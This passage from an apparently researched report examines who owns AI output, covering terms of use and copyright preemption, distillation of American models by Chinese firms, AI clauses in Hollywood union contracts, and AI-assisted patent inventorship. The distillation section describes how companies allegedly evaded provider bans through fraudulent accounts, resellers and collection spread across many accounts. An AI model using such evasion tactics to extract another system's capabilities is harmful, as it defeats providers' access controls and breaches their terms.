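Developers nevertheless restrict what customers do with the output. The terms that Henderson and Lemley collected from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbade customers to use the companies' services to build competing models. Meta, which lets people download its Llama models, once banned them from using Llama's output to improve other language models.

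Such terms can be valid contracts, and American courts usually enforce a website's terms if it gives customers reasonable notice. But the terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. If a customer posts 50,000 chatbot answers online, a competitor that never opened an account can train a model on them without breaking any promise. Researchers have published many collections of chatbot answers.

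Copyright law may also override some of the terms. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. The court in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* held that a contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it affects only the people who made it. Other courts disagree. The website Genius accused Google of taking song lyrics its users had transcribed. Genius didn't own the songs, so it sued over its terms of use. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim. Henderson and Lemley think training a model on a chatbot's answers is almost the same situation, since the chatbot's developer would be using a contract to control copying of something it doesn't own.

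A California judge, William Alsup, went further in 2024 in a case about Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts from the social network X. He ruled that X could not use its terms to create "its own private copyright system". A rule that binds X's hundreds of millions of users affects the public almost as much as a law would, unlike a bargain between two companies.

A more recent ruling favours developers who want to enforce their terms. Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. On 30 March 2026 a federal judge in California disagreed and sent the case back to a state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort And Contract Claims Not Preempted By Federal Copyright Act* (2026). The judge found that the claims went beyond copying, because Reddit alleged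 that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and broken promises that protected users' privacy. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had done so.

Anthropic was therefore arguing for a broad reading of preemption that other companies could have used against its own terms. Henderson and Lemley criticise developers more broadly for inconsistency, since many defend their right to train on other people's work while forbidding others to train on their models' output. They expect courts to be especially wary of terms that prohibit competition. As of December 2024, they had found no model developer that had sued to enforce its terms of use, although people broke them openly.

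### Distillation and the six Chinese companies

The most valuable use of these answers is distillation, or training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't copy the stronger model's weights, and the new model usually gains only some of its abilities.

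AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. A developer that has paid for an answer can use it to train any number of models.

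In September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these models, and that Chinese companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the American developers' ban on customers in China. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its scale, the use of false accounts and the breach of terms of use.

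American officials had already raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July, at talks in Chengdu. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments. If nobody owns the outputs, they could act against such theft and still allow distillation.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

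Anthropic's own figures support some caution. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million. Yet DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*.

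The agencies allege much wider use by DeepSeek, covering models from four American developers. But some details don't fit. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release it until that August.

### Can a developer sue over distillation?

Copyright is unlikely to help a developer stop distillation, because the developer doesn't own the answers that distillation takes. Sokhansanj explains that distillation doesn't copy any patented method either. A trade secret claim is difficult because anyone with an account can see the answers. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* makes a similar objection under European law, which also allows some reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it.

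Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* argues the opposing view, that distillation differs from taking apart a machine one has bought because the AI developer has chosen to sell only limited access to its model. On this view, the secret is everything the model learned through expensive training, and millions of coordinated questions can extract part of it even if no single answer is secret. An American appeals court accepted a related idea when it let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass copying of life insurance quotes from a website. That case is a weaker precedent for distillation because it also involved allegations of copied software.

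The claim would be stronger if a distiller obtained something that ordinary customers can't see, such as a model's full hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that this had happened. Two months later, the security agencies listed extracting reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics, but that could include reasoning the models show to any customer.

Contract law is therefore "the real battleground", according to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*. But to enforce a contract, a developer has to find out who opened a false account and then collect damages from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

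Developers may also be able to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. Breaking a website's terms isn't normally enough to violate the Act, but Sokhansanj thinks a company might violate it by using false credentials to return after a developer has banned the company. The offence would be getting around the ban, not training on the model's answers.

### Bans, altered answers and government help

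American developers have relied mainly on controlling access. They ban accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and the security agencies advise them to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. Such collection is difficult to detect when it is spread across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

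The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could harm honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others will flag 900 distillers and 4,995 honest customers. About 85 percent of those receiving worse answers would be honest customers, who might not know their answers had been altered.

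Developers have also asked for government help. In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation campaign against it, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a Chinese expert who calls such accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it.

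The White House issued a memorandum on Chinese distillation in April 2026, and a House committee approved a bill that could lead to sanctions. Sokhansanj supports helping developers share information about fraudulent accounts, but opposes giving them a new property right in model outputs. Such a right could prevent smaller companies from building legitimate competing models and concentrate AI in the firms with the most computing power and user data.

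### What the shift to secrecy costs

Distillation can speed up automation. Reuters reports that Beijing encourages the practice as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in Chinese manufacturing. Suppose inspecting a product costs a factory 10 cents with a worker, 15 cents with a leading American model and 2 cents with a smaller model distilled from it. The factory automates only once the smaller model exists. If the American developer could forbid distillation everywhere, the worker might keep the job for longer.

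Distillation could slow later progress if it takes so much revenue from developers that they invest less in new models. But a developer can still charge for access before others catch up, and it gains a new lead each time it releases a better model. The net effect on automation depends on how quickly distilled models appear and how much developers cut their investment, and the available figures don't measure either.

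The clearest drawback is that companies have a reason to reveal less. A developer that shows a model's full reasoning helps customers check the answer, but also gives better training material to anyone trying to distill the model. If it releases the weights, researchers can study the model directly, but the developer may be unable to enforce conditions on how people use it. Meta sent takedown notices when people posted its early Llama model without permission, then gave up as copies spread. A developer that wants to prohibit harmful uses therefore has more control if it keeps the model on its own servers. Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws against the harmful uses themselves, which would apply even to people who had not accepted a contract.

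Software companies face a similar choice, and those that already run online services have an advantage. Suppose an independent programmer uses AI to make a photo-editing tool and sells it for $20. If customers install it, a rival may copy the AI-written parts. The programmer could keep the code on a server instead, but if the server costs $500 a month, it takes 25 sales each month just to cover that. A large company that already has servers and subscribers can add the same tool at little extra cost.

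## Has the rule protected jobs in film and television?

Film studios can earn money from one story or character for decades, so the human authorship requirement should affect them more than most firms. Doctorow predicted in 2023 that they would keep paying writers to avoid losing copyright. The major studios seem to have avoided AI scripts since then, though they have used AI for other work. But within months of the district court's ruling against Thaler, writers and actors also won contracts that limit AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the studios' restraint is due to copyright.

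### What the writers won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, negotiates one contract with all the major studios. The two sides agreed on terms in late September 2023, after a strike that lasted most of the summer. WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), the memorandum that records those terms, contains a new Article 72 on generative AI. Under it, an AI system is not a writer and the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, stories and other writers' work.

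Screenwriters earn less for rewriting a script than for writing one. A studio could therefore have generated a poor first draft and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Article 72 prevents this. A company that gives a writer an unpublished AI script to rewrite must tell her where it came from and pay her at least the minimum for an original screenplay. The AI text doesn't count as source material when the guild decides her credit, and working from it doesn't deprive her of the special rights that writers keep in original stories.

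Suppose the minimum is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite, and an AI draft costs $5. A studio that started from the AI draft would save almost $60,000 without Article 72, but nothing with it. In the earlier model, C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>A</sub> is about zero, so automation isn't profitable even if φ is 1.

Article 72 doesn't stop a studio from filming an AI script without hiring a writer, but copyright could give the studio a reason to hire one. It would own no copyright in the script, and to get some it would need a person to rework the text creatively. If it hired a guild member to do this, it would owe her the full fee. Doctorow worried about studios paying a writer a pittance to polish an AI script, but the contract rules that out for the companies that signed it.

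The contract also requires writers to get the company's consent before using a program such as ChatGPT to write, though the company can't make them use one. The company may refuse any use that could harm the "copyrightability" of the work. This shows that studios were thinking about ownership, but the clause restricts only writers' use of AI and doesn't stop studios from replacing writers with it.

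If the company consents, the contract treats everything the writer hands in as literary material, including the parts that came from AI, so she gets full pay even though copyright may cover only part of the script.

### Actors, replicas and synthetics

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023. Its members ratified a new agreement on 5 December with 78 percent in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). Much of its AI section concerns digital replicas, computer-made copies of a particular actor's face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024) explains that the employer owns the material it creates from an actor's work, but can't use a replica without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. SAG-AFTRA also told members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica, so an actor may find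 it hard to say no.

The agreement has separate terms for synthetics, which are AI characters that look like real people but don't resemble any identifiable actor and aren't voiced by a person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress". In 2023 producers promised only to notify the union and bargain before using one.

Copyright law doesn't distinguish between a digital replica of an actor and a synthetic performer. If an AI system determined how the footage looks, the studio may not own the copyright in either case. The difference matters a great deal to actors, because only a replica earns someone a fee.

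### The 2026 negotiations

Both unions negotiated new four-year contracts in 2026. The writers kept Article 72 and gained one new AI term. According to the WGA, a company that licenses writers' scripts, or the films and shows based on them, to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild. The guild can then ask to discuss the licensing deal, including payment for writers, but the term doesn't guarantee them a share. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary of the contract "fairly light" on AI.

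The actors gained more. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these changes, among others:

- Producers can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the same protections apply.
- A producer that uses a replica made by somebody else, such as the actor, must pay at least the daily minimum for a performer. Before, the two sides could agree on any fee.
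- Producers will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, starting with films and shows that begin shooting in July 2027. The 2023 agreement let them do this without asking.
- Producers can't use replicas to get around a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused to work.

Producers also agreed that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must show that it adds something a replica of a real actor couldn't, which steers them towards using replicas, for which actors are paid.

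Before the talks, people expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", which would require a producer using a synthetic performer to pay the union what an actor would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the studios would not accept it because synthetics were still hypothetical for them. The two sides settled on negotiation and arbitration instead, and left "significant additional value" undefined. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the union, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty itself will deter producers.

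The risk of an arbitration award could well lead producers to hire actors instead of using synthetic performers. Suppose a role pays $10,000 and a synthetic performer costs $500, a saving of $9,500. An arbitrator can award more than the actor's lost pay. If the award would be $40,000, a producer who sees more than a 24 percent chance of losing should hire the actor, even before counting the month's delay.

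Members approved the deal with 91.4 percent in favour, as Screen Daily reported.

### Copyright or collective bargaining?

Doctorow wrote in Pluralistic that the Thaler ruling had given the strikers "a gigantic piece of leverage". The writers reached their deal about five weeks later, which fits his claim, but by then the strike had held up production for months, and that alone could explain the studios' concessions. John Rogers, who helps lead the guild's work on AI, recalls that the studios at first refused even to discuss AI protections, but he doesn't credit the ruling with changing their minds.

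By May 2024, Doctorow himself was presenting the writers' strike as a success for labour law. He pointed to sectoral bargaining, in which a union negotiates with all the major employers in an industry at once, and said American law forbids it in nearly every other labour market. He still called the lack of copyright a "substantial hurdle" for companies that want to sell AI work.

The writers' and actors' contract terms don't depend on copyright. Even if Congress granted full copyright in AI output, a studio would owe a writer the full screenplay fee for reworking an AI script, at least until the writers' contract ends in May 2030. Artists who work outside these contracts have only the copyright rule, which guarantees them neither a fee nor a say in how studios use AI.

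If the rule had greatly increased workers' bargaining power, their pay might reflect it. Most of the writers' minimums rise by 1.5 percent in the first year of the 2026 contract and by 3 percent in each of the next three. Actors get 3 percent a year, compared with 7, 4 and 3.5 percent under the 2023 deal, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. These raises include no obvious bonus from the rule, but they are weak evidence against Doctorow's argument because the writers put much of their effort into rescuing their health fund and a shortage of work weakens any union.

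### Netflix's guidelines

Netflix published rules on generative AI for its production partners in August 2025. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* lists five conditions. The output must not copy other people's protected material, the tool must not store or train on production data, and the tool should run in a secure system where possible. Generated material should be temporary and stay out of the finished production, and AI must not replace performances or union-covered work without consent. If a project doesn't clearly meet all five, the producer must ask Netflix for guidance.

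Netflix lets producers use AI for moodboards, reference images and temporary mock-ups if they tell their Netflix contact in advance, according to Cineuropa. They need written approval to generate main characters, important visual elements or settings. Netflix wants early notice of AI material even in the background of a shot, because it can raise "legal, trust or copyright issues". The rules also cover outside vendors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. This matters because studios buy much of their effects work from vendors.

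Netflix's guidelines are stricter for characters than for sketches, which is consistent with wanting to own its characters. But Netflix also has other reasons to be careful, since a generated hero might resemble another studio's character and lead to a lawsuit, or take work from a union member. Most of the five conditions would still make sense if AI output had full copyright.

Netflix has also put AI footage in a finished show, *The Eternaut*, released in spring 2025. That July, its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said the series contained the company's first final footage made with generative AI. The footage shows a building collapsing, and Sarandos said AI had helped finish it "10 times faster" than traditional tools would have, according to Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025).

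### Disney's abandoned double

The best-known case of a studio worrying about ownership involves Disney's live-action *Moana*. Disney wanted Dwayne Johnson's cousin, Tanoai Reed, to stand in for him in a few shots, with the AI company Metaphysic putting Johnson's face over Reed's. Johnson agreed, and Disney negotiated with Metaphysic on and off for 18 months, but Disney decided to leave the footage out of the film. The Wall Street Journal reported this in August 2025, and Slashdot's *Disney Struggles With How to Use AI* quotes the article at length.

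Techdirt's *Disney Scraps Deepfake Dwayne Johnson After Lawyers Panic About The Public Domain* argues that Disney gave up its plan to deepfake Johnson "purely" because parts of the film might have no copyright. According to the Journal, Disney's lawyers worried that the company couldn't claim every element of the film, but they also worried about data security and had "a host of other concerns". The quoted passages don't show which of these led Disney to drop the plan.

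Disney probably would have lost little if others had copied the shots. Johnson plays Maui, who first appeared in Disney's 2016 cartoon, so anyone who used the shots to sell Maui toys would still infringe Disney's rights in the character. Techdirt thinks that a few unprotected clips would not stop people from paying to see the film. If fear of losing copyright did stop the plan, Disney gave up using AI even though φ was close to 1. Companies act on what they believe about φ, so an unclear rule can deter them more than a clear one. This extra deterrence may fade as courts settle what studios own.

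The plan also tells us little about jobs. It would have saved one film star some days of shooting and given his cousin work.

Disney dropped another AI plan for reasons unrelated to ownership. Executives wanted an AI program to improvise the answers of a character called Bit in *Tron: Ares*, with an actor providing the voice. According to the Journal, they feared bad publicity while the company was negotiating with the unions. In 1989, Disney also kept quiet about a handful of computer-made images in *The Little Mermaid*, worried that fans might mind that artists hadn't drawn every frame by hand.

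Disney and Epic Games let players talk to an AI-generated Darth Vader in the video game *Fortnite*. Disney already owned the character, so the lack of copyright in his improvised lines was not much of a threat.

### Where a missing copyright costs little

The table compares the main uses of AI that appear in the studios' guidelines, contracts and productions. It shows which uses companies have allowed or tried, but not how often each occurs.

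| Use of AI | What companies have done | What a rival could lawfully take |
|---|---|---|
| Moodboards and early sketches | Netflix allows them if producers tell it first | Very little, because the public doesn't see them |
| Effects shots | Netflix used one in *The Eternaut* | The generated parts of a short clip |
| Dubbing with an actor's replica | The 2023 actors' deal allowed it without consent | Very little, because the script and film have owners |
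| Background images | Netflix wants to know early | The background on its own |
| New main characters | Netflix requires written approval | The character, for toys or another film |

Copying would do little damage in any of these uses except new characters. Suppose artists would charge $200,000 to animate a collapsing building and AI cuts the cost to $40,000, saving the studio $160,000. A rival might reuse the clip, but the studio would lose only what it could have earned by licensing it, perhaps $5,000. The human authorship requirement therefore gives the studio almost no reason to keep paying effects artists for such a shot.

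A new hero is more like the toy company's character, so the rule may protect a few character designers but not the many more people who make sketches, backgrounds and effects. It may not even protect everyone who sketches those heroes, because a designer could use AI to explore a hundred ideas and then draw the final version by hand, and the studio would own that drawing.

### What studios still own

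Studios own far more than the footage in any one film. *The Character Without an Author* (Vallens, 2026), a law firm's analysis, starts from the fact that courts have long protected some characters, including Rocky, Godzilla, E.T. and James Bond, separately from the films they appear in.

The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, requires a character to have both a look and a personality, to be recognisable whenever it appears, and to be especially distinctive. In 2025 the court found that "Eleanor", the Ford Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, met none of these requirements because it had no personality, its appearance kept changing, and it wasn't distinctive enough among the sports cars of action films.

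If a studio generates a new scene with a character that passes this test, the scene may have no copyright, but the character probably keeps its own. Vallens thinks a new character, such as a cat with wings, would probably have no protection if someone simply asked an AI system to produce it. It is unclear whether that person could gain protection later by redrawing the character and writing books about it. He also thinks that if a studio generates many inconsistent versions of an established character, a court may find it harder to say what the character is.

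Suppose two films would each earn $10 million, and AI would save $1 million on either. One is a sequel with a famous character, and the studio expects a φ of 0.95. The other has a new AI-generated hero and a φ of 0.5. Using AI would lose the studio $500,000 in revenue on the sequel and $5 million on the new film, so AI is worth using only on the sequel. The rule may therefore lead studios to use AI more in old franchises and keep more of the human design work in original films. It also favours companies that already own famous characters over newcomers.

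Trademarks also stop rivals from passing off a film or toy as the studio's own, but they don't protect the footage itself.

Copyright also protects the finished film as a whole. Even if AI made some of the shots, people usually wrote the script, composed the music and edited the scenes. Someone who uploads the entire film copies all of that human work. As with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a rival can safely take only the AI-made parts, and in a film even those may show a character the studio owns.

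### Fewer jobs, for several reasons

Screenwriters have lost work since 2023, but AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA says that an "industry contraction" has reduced the number of jobs and that more writers now depend on credits from earlier work to keep their health insurance between jobs. The summary gives no job count and doesn't mention AI as a cause.

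The guild has also looked for AI scripts. The 2023 contract lets it question each company about AI at least twice a year. Written By, the guild's magazine, reported in 2025 that after meeting every major studio, the guild had seen no evidence that they were generating written material with AI or giving writers AI material to work on. The guild has a strong incentive to publicise such a case, so its failure to find one is some evidence that studios weren't doing this. But the guild depends partly on what studios choose to tell it, and the report is more than a year old and doesn't cover effects artists or illustrators.

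We couldn't tell what AI had done from a count of jobs alone. Suppose streaming services order 150 shows instead of 200, and each still employs ten writers. Writing jobs fall from 2,000 to 1,500 without any automation. If the services still order 200 shows but employ only seven or eight writers on each, jobs fall by about the same amount, and AI becomes a more plausible cause. Even then, studios might be asking fewer people to do more work, which the guild was complaining about before ChatGPT.

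Jobs in effects work are harder to track because studios can send the work abroad. If a Los Angeles company loses 100 jobs and a Canadian company gains 100, American employment falls but machines have replaced nobody. Human hours per finished shot would be a better measure. Judging by Sarandos's figure, they can fall steeply. If a shot that took 500 hours now takes 50, a studio must order ten times as many shots to keep the same people busy. But if the budget for *The Eternaut* could never have covered its collapsing building with older tools, AI took no work from anyone on that shot.

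The research on artists' earnings discussed earlier doesn't settle the matter either, because it stops in 2023, before Netflix used AI in finished footage.

### How Doctorow's prediction has fared

Doctorow was largely right about scripts, at least at the companies that signed the writers' contract. As far as the guild could tell in 2025, studios were not using AI scripts, despite strong financial reasons to try them. He was also right that studios care about ownership, as Article 72 and the negotiations over *Moana* show.

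But he expected the fear of losing copyright to keep creative workers employed in general, and the evidence for that is poor. Studios have accepted AI in sketches and effects, which employ many people but where studios have little to lose from copying. Where they held back, they usually also had a union contract, a worried audience or a possible lawsuit to consider.

Companies that never signed the union contracts would provide a better test, because they face the same copyright law as Disney and Netflix but don't have to pay a writer a full screenplay fee for reworking an AI draft. One place to look is micro-dramas, very short shows that people watch on their phones. The 2026 actors' deal leaves the terms for these shows mostly open, and the major studios had barely begun to make them. If independent producers of micro-dramas also keep hiring writers when AI scripts are cheaper and just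 as popular, copyright is probably part of the reason. If they switch to AI, the union contract was probably the main reason the big studios kept hiring writers.

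## Does refusing to name AI as an inventor change research?

American patent law requires a human creator too, but it tests an invention as a whole. Under copyright law, a comic's publisher owns the parts made by people, and rivals may copy the parts made by AI. If a person conceived an invention, the patent covers all of it, including anything an AI system suggested; otherwise the patent is invalid. A drug company therefore has far more at stake in whether one of its chemists counts as the inventor than a publisher has in the copyright on one picture.

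### Thaler's patent cases

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, who also brought the railway picture case, applied for American patents on a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container". He named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor and said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either. The Patent Office refused both applications, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The judges left open whether people can patent what they invent with AI's help. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, sees a similar pattern in Thaler's copyright and patent defeats, though the patent judges had clearer wording to interpret, since the Copyright Act never defines "author".

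In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result. It rejected Thaler's argument that owning the machine entitled him to patent what it produced. British law can therefore give a user copyright in a computer-generated picture, under section 9(3), but has nothing similar for a computer-generated invention. South Africa granted patents that name DABUS as the inventor, though its patent office checks the paperwork rather than the merits.

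### Naming a person instead

Most companies avoid Thaler's problem by naming a scientist. The current American rules are in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office published on 28 November 2025. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The person using it is the inventor if she conceived the invention, which requires "a specific, settled idea" of how to solve the problem. Setting a general goal or planning the research is not enough.

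This guidance replaced a February 2024 version that used the courts' test for joint inventors. Under that test, a person's contribution must be significant relative to the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain what is already well known. The office now says the test makes no sense for one person working with AI, because an AI system can't be a joint inventor. It still applies when several people work together. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, point out that the underlying law didn't change. A new administration wanted examiners to apply it more flexibly.

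Read literally, though, the new test could be harder to pass. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. It returns a structure she would never have thought of, and she makes the molecule and finds that it works. Under the 2024 approach, she could argue that her experiments were a significant contribution. Now she needs to have conceived the molecule herself. She has a settled idea of it after reading the output, but anyone else who read it would too. The guidance states that AI can "generate ideas" but doesn't explain what happens when the AI supplies the complete decisive idea.

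Examiners rarely have to face this question, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. It tells examiners to reject applications that list an AI system. According to Mishcon de Reya, the court in a later British case accepted that Thaler would probably have met no objection if he had named himself and not mentioned the AI. Apart from Thaler, who was trying to make a point, hardly anyone is therefore known to have lost a patent over the refusal to recognise AI inventors.

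The same guidance covers design patents, which protect the look of a manufactured object. This may help the toy company, because its named designer gets the same presumption and doesn't have to disclaim AI material. But if the designer only typed a request and the AI determined the toy's shape, the patent may not survive a lawsuit.

### When a rival challenges the patent

A company accused of infringing a patent has good reason to ask who conceived the invention, and courts don't have to follow the patent office's guidance. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* (April 2026), which wasn't about AI, the Federal Circuit held patents invalid because the owner had left off an inventor and couldn't correct the mistake. A court can correct such a mistake only after everyone concerned has received notice and a chance to be heard, and nobody could find the missing inventor. Crowell & Moring's *Who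 Invented That?* (2026) advises companies that use AI to take the decision seriously. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) adds that the records of an AI-assisted project may show plenty of human activity without showing which person, if any, had the idea.

The law firm Nixon Peabody expects more defendants to argue that a patent has no human inventor, according to a summary of its advice in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). A patent consists of numbered claims, each describing something the owner can stop others from doing. The Congressional Research Service explains that joint inventors don't each have to contribute to every claim. But Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim with no human inventor could cause the other claims to fail too.

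The firm therefore wants companies to save prompts that show a person directing the work. A researcher who gives an AI system the genetic data of particular cancer patients, and tells it which conditions a gene must meet, has a fairly good record of that direction. One who asks it to find possible treatments in all available cancer data needs to show creative selection or testing afterwards. If no person clearly conceived the invention, the firm suggests keeping it secret or having people improve it until they have an invention of their own to patent.

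### A name on the form or real human work?

*Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output* (Döttling, Emery and Zhao, 2026) models a firm that chooses between AI and human researchers when the authorities can see only a noisy signal of how much human work went in. Under some conditions, the intellectual property system "kills" the use of AI, but sufficiently cheap AI can instead "kill" the intellectual property system or turn protection into a subsidy for human work.

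Whether human work on an AI's invention is worth paying for depends on the patent's value and the risk of a challenge. Suppose a patent would add $100 million to a drug's profits. It has an 80 percent chance of surviving a challenge if the company only puts a scientist's name on the form, and a 95 percent chance if chemists redesign the AI's molecule and keep records. The redesign is then worth $15 million to the company, far more than the $1 million it might cost. For a kitchen gadget whose patent adds $100,000, the same improvement is worth only $15,000, so the company may just put a name on the form. If rivals never challenge such patents, the human work adds nothing to the value of either one.

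Neither company has a reason to give up the AI search that came first. A strict rule would reduce the use of AI mainly if courts refused to count human work that starts from an AI's output, because companies would then have to keep AI out of early research or conceal its use. Otherwise, companies would probably put more human work into valuable inventions and keep better records on the rest. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that investors should price doubts about inventorship into the value of AI-assisted inventions. Weak records would then lower the value of a company's inventions even if nobody ever sued.

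No published study appears to have measured whether the inventorship rulings changed patenting or research spending. *Thaler v. Vidal* would make a poor test because it forbade naming an AI as an inventor, which companies weren't doing. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) proposes an experiment in which companies and universities file applications for inventions with different levels of human involvement, to see which ones examiners and courts accept. The results would show how much human involvement the law requires, but not how much that requirement affects research.

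### An algorithm with no human discoverer

Some results now have no plausible human inventor. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a new method for 3-SAT, the famous computer science problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false choices can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of the choices. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of choices. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

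Somebody presumably chose the problem, but that only sets a general goal, which isn't conception. Improving the explanation afterwards isn't conception either. If the algorithm were an ordinary invention, Anthropic would struggle to name an inventor truthfully.

Abstract mathematics is also hard to patent, even when a human discovers it. In an August memorandum, USPTO (2025) reminds examiners that mathematical concepts are one of the three groups of abstract ideas, which a patent can't cover on their own. But a person who worked out how to use the algorithm in a machine that checks chip designs might be able to patent that use, and would be its human inventor.

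The lack of a patent did not stop the research, and Anthropic released the paper under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the successful run would have cost $350, excluding model training and any failed attempts. Checking the proof was also cheap because a computer can verify its formal version, but nobody can check a new medicine that way.

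### Why a drug is different from a proof

AI has made the first step of drug discovery much cheaper. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes tests in which Claude designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target. Claude later sped up more than 30 of the models that scientists use for such work, making them about four times faster on average. But a protein that attaches to its target needs much more development before it can become a medicine. Published estimates of the cost of bringing a new drug to market, including failures, range from about $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion, and trials in patients account for much of that.

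A generic manufacturer does not pay for those trials. It only has to show that its copy is equivalent to the original, which is why managers in the surveys discussed earlier valued patents much more in the drug industry than in others.

Drug companies have a substitute for patents that doesn't depend on inventorship. Regulatory exclusivity is a period after approval in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not accept or approve copies that rely on the original company's trials. For a new chemical drug, a generic manufacturer has to wait five years before it can apply. For a biological drug, such as an antibody or another protein, the FDA can't approve a copy for 12 years. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years. A rival can often avoid these waits by running and paying for its own trials.

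The table uses a hypothetical drug to show the size of this effect. The drug sells for 15 years, earning $200 million a year before copies arrive and $20 million a year afterwards. Trials, including those of failed candidates, cost $1 billion. Approving a generic takes about a year.

| Protection | Copies arrive after | Total earnings | Left after paying for trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent with 12 years left at approval | 12 years | $2.46 billion | $1.46 billion |
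| No patent, biological drug | 12 years | $2.46 billion | $1.46 billion |
| No patent, chemical drug | 6 years | $1.38 billion | $380 million |
| No patent and no regulatory exclusivity | 1 year | $480 million | Loss of $520 million |

Without a patent, the chemical drug would barely break even once we account for how long the company waits for its money. At an 8 percent annual interest rate, the $1.38 billion is worth only about $1 billion on the day sales begin, and the company paid for the trials years before that. The biological drug would still make a healthy profit.

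If courts began to strike down patents on AI-designed drugs, companies might use AI more for biological drugs and less for chemical ones. They might also assign more chemists to the chemical drugs to keep those patents valid. But a company that dropped a drug altogether would hire neither the chemists nor the people who run the trials.

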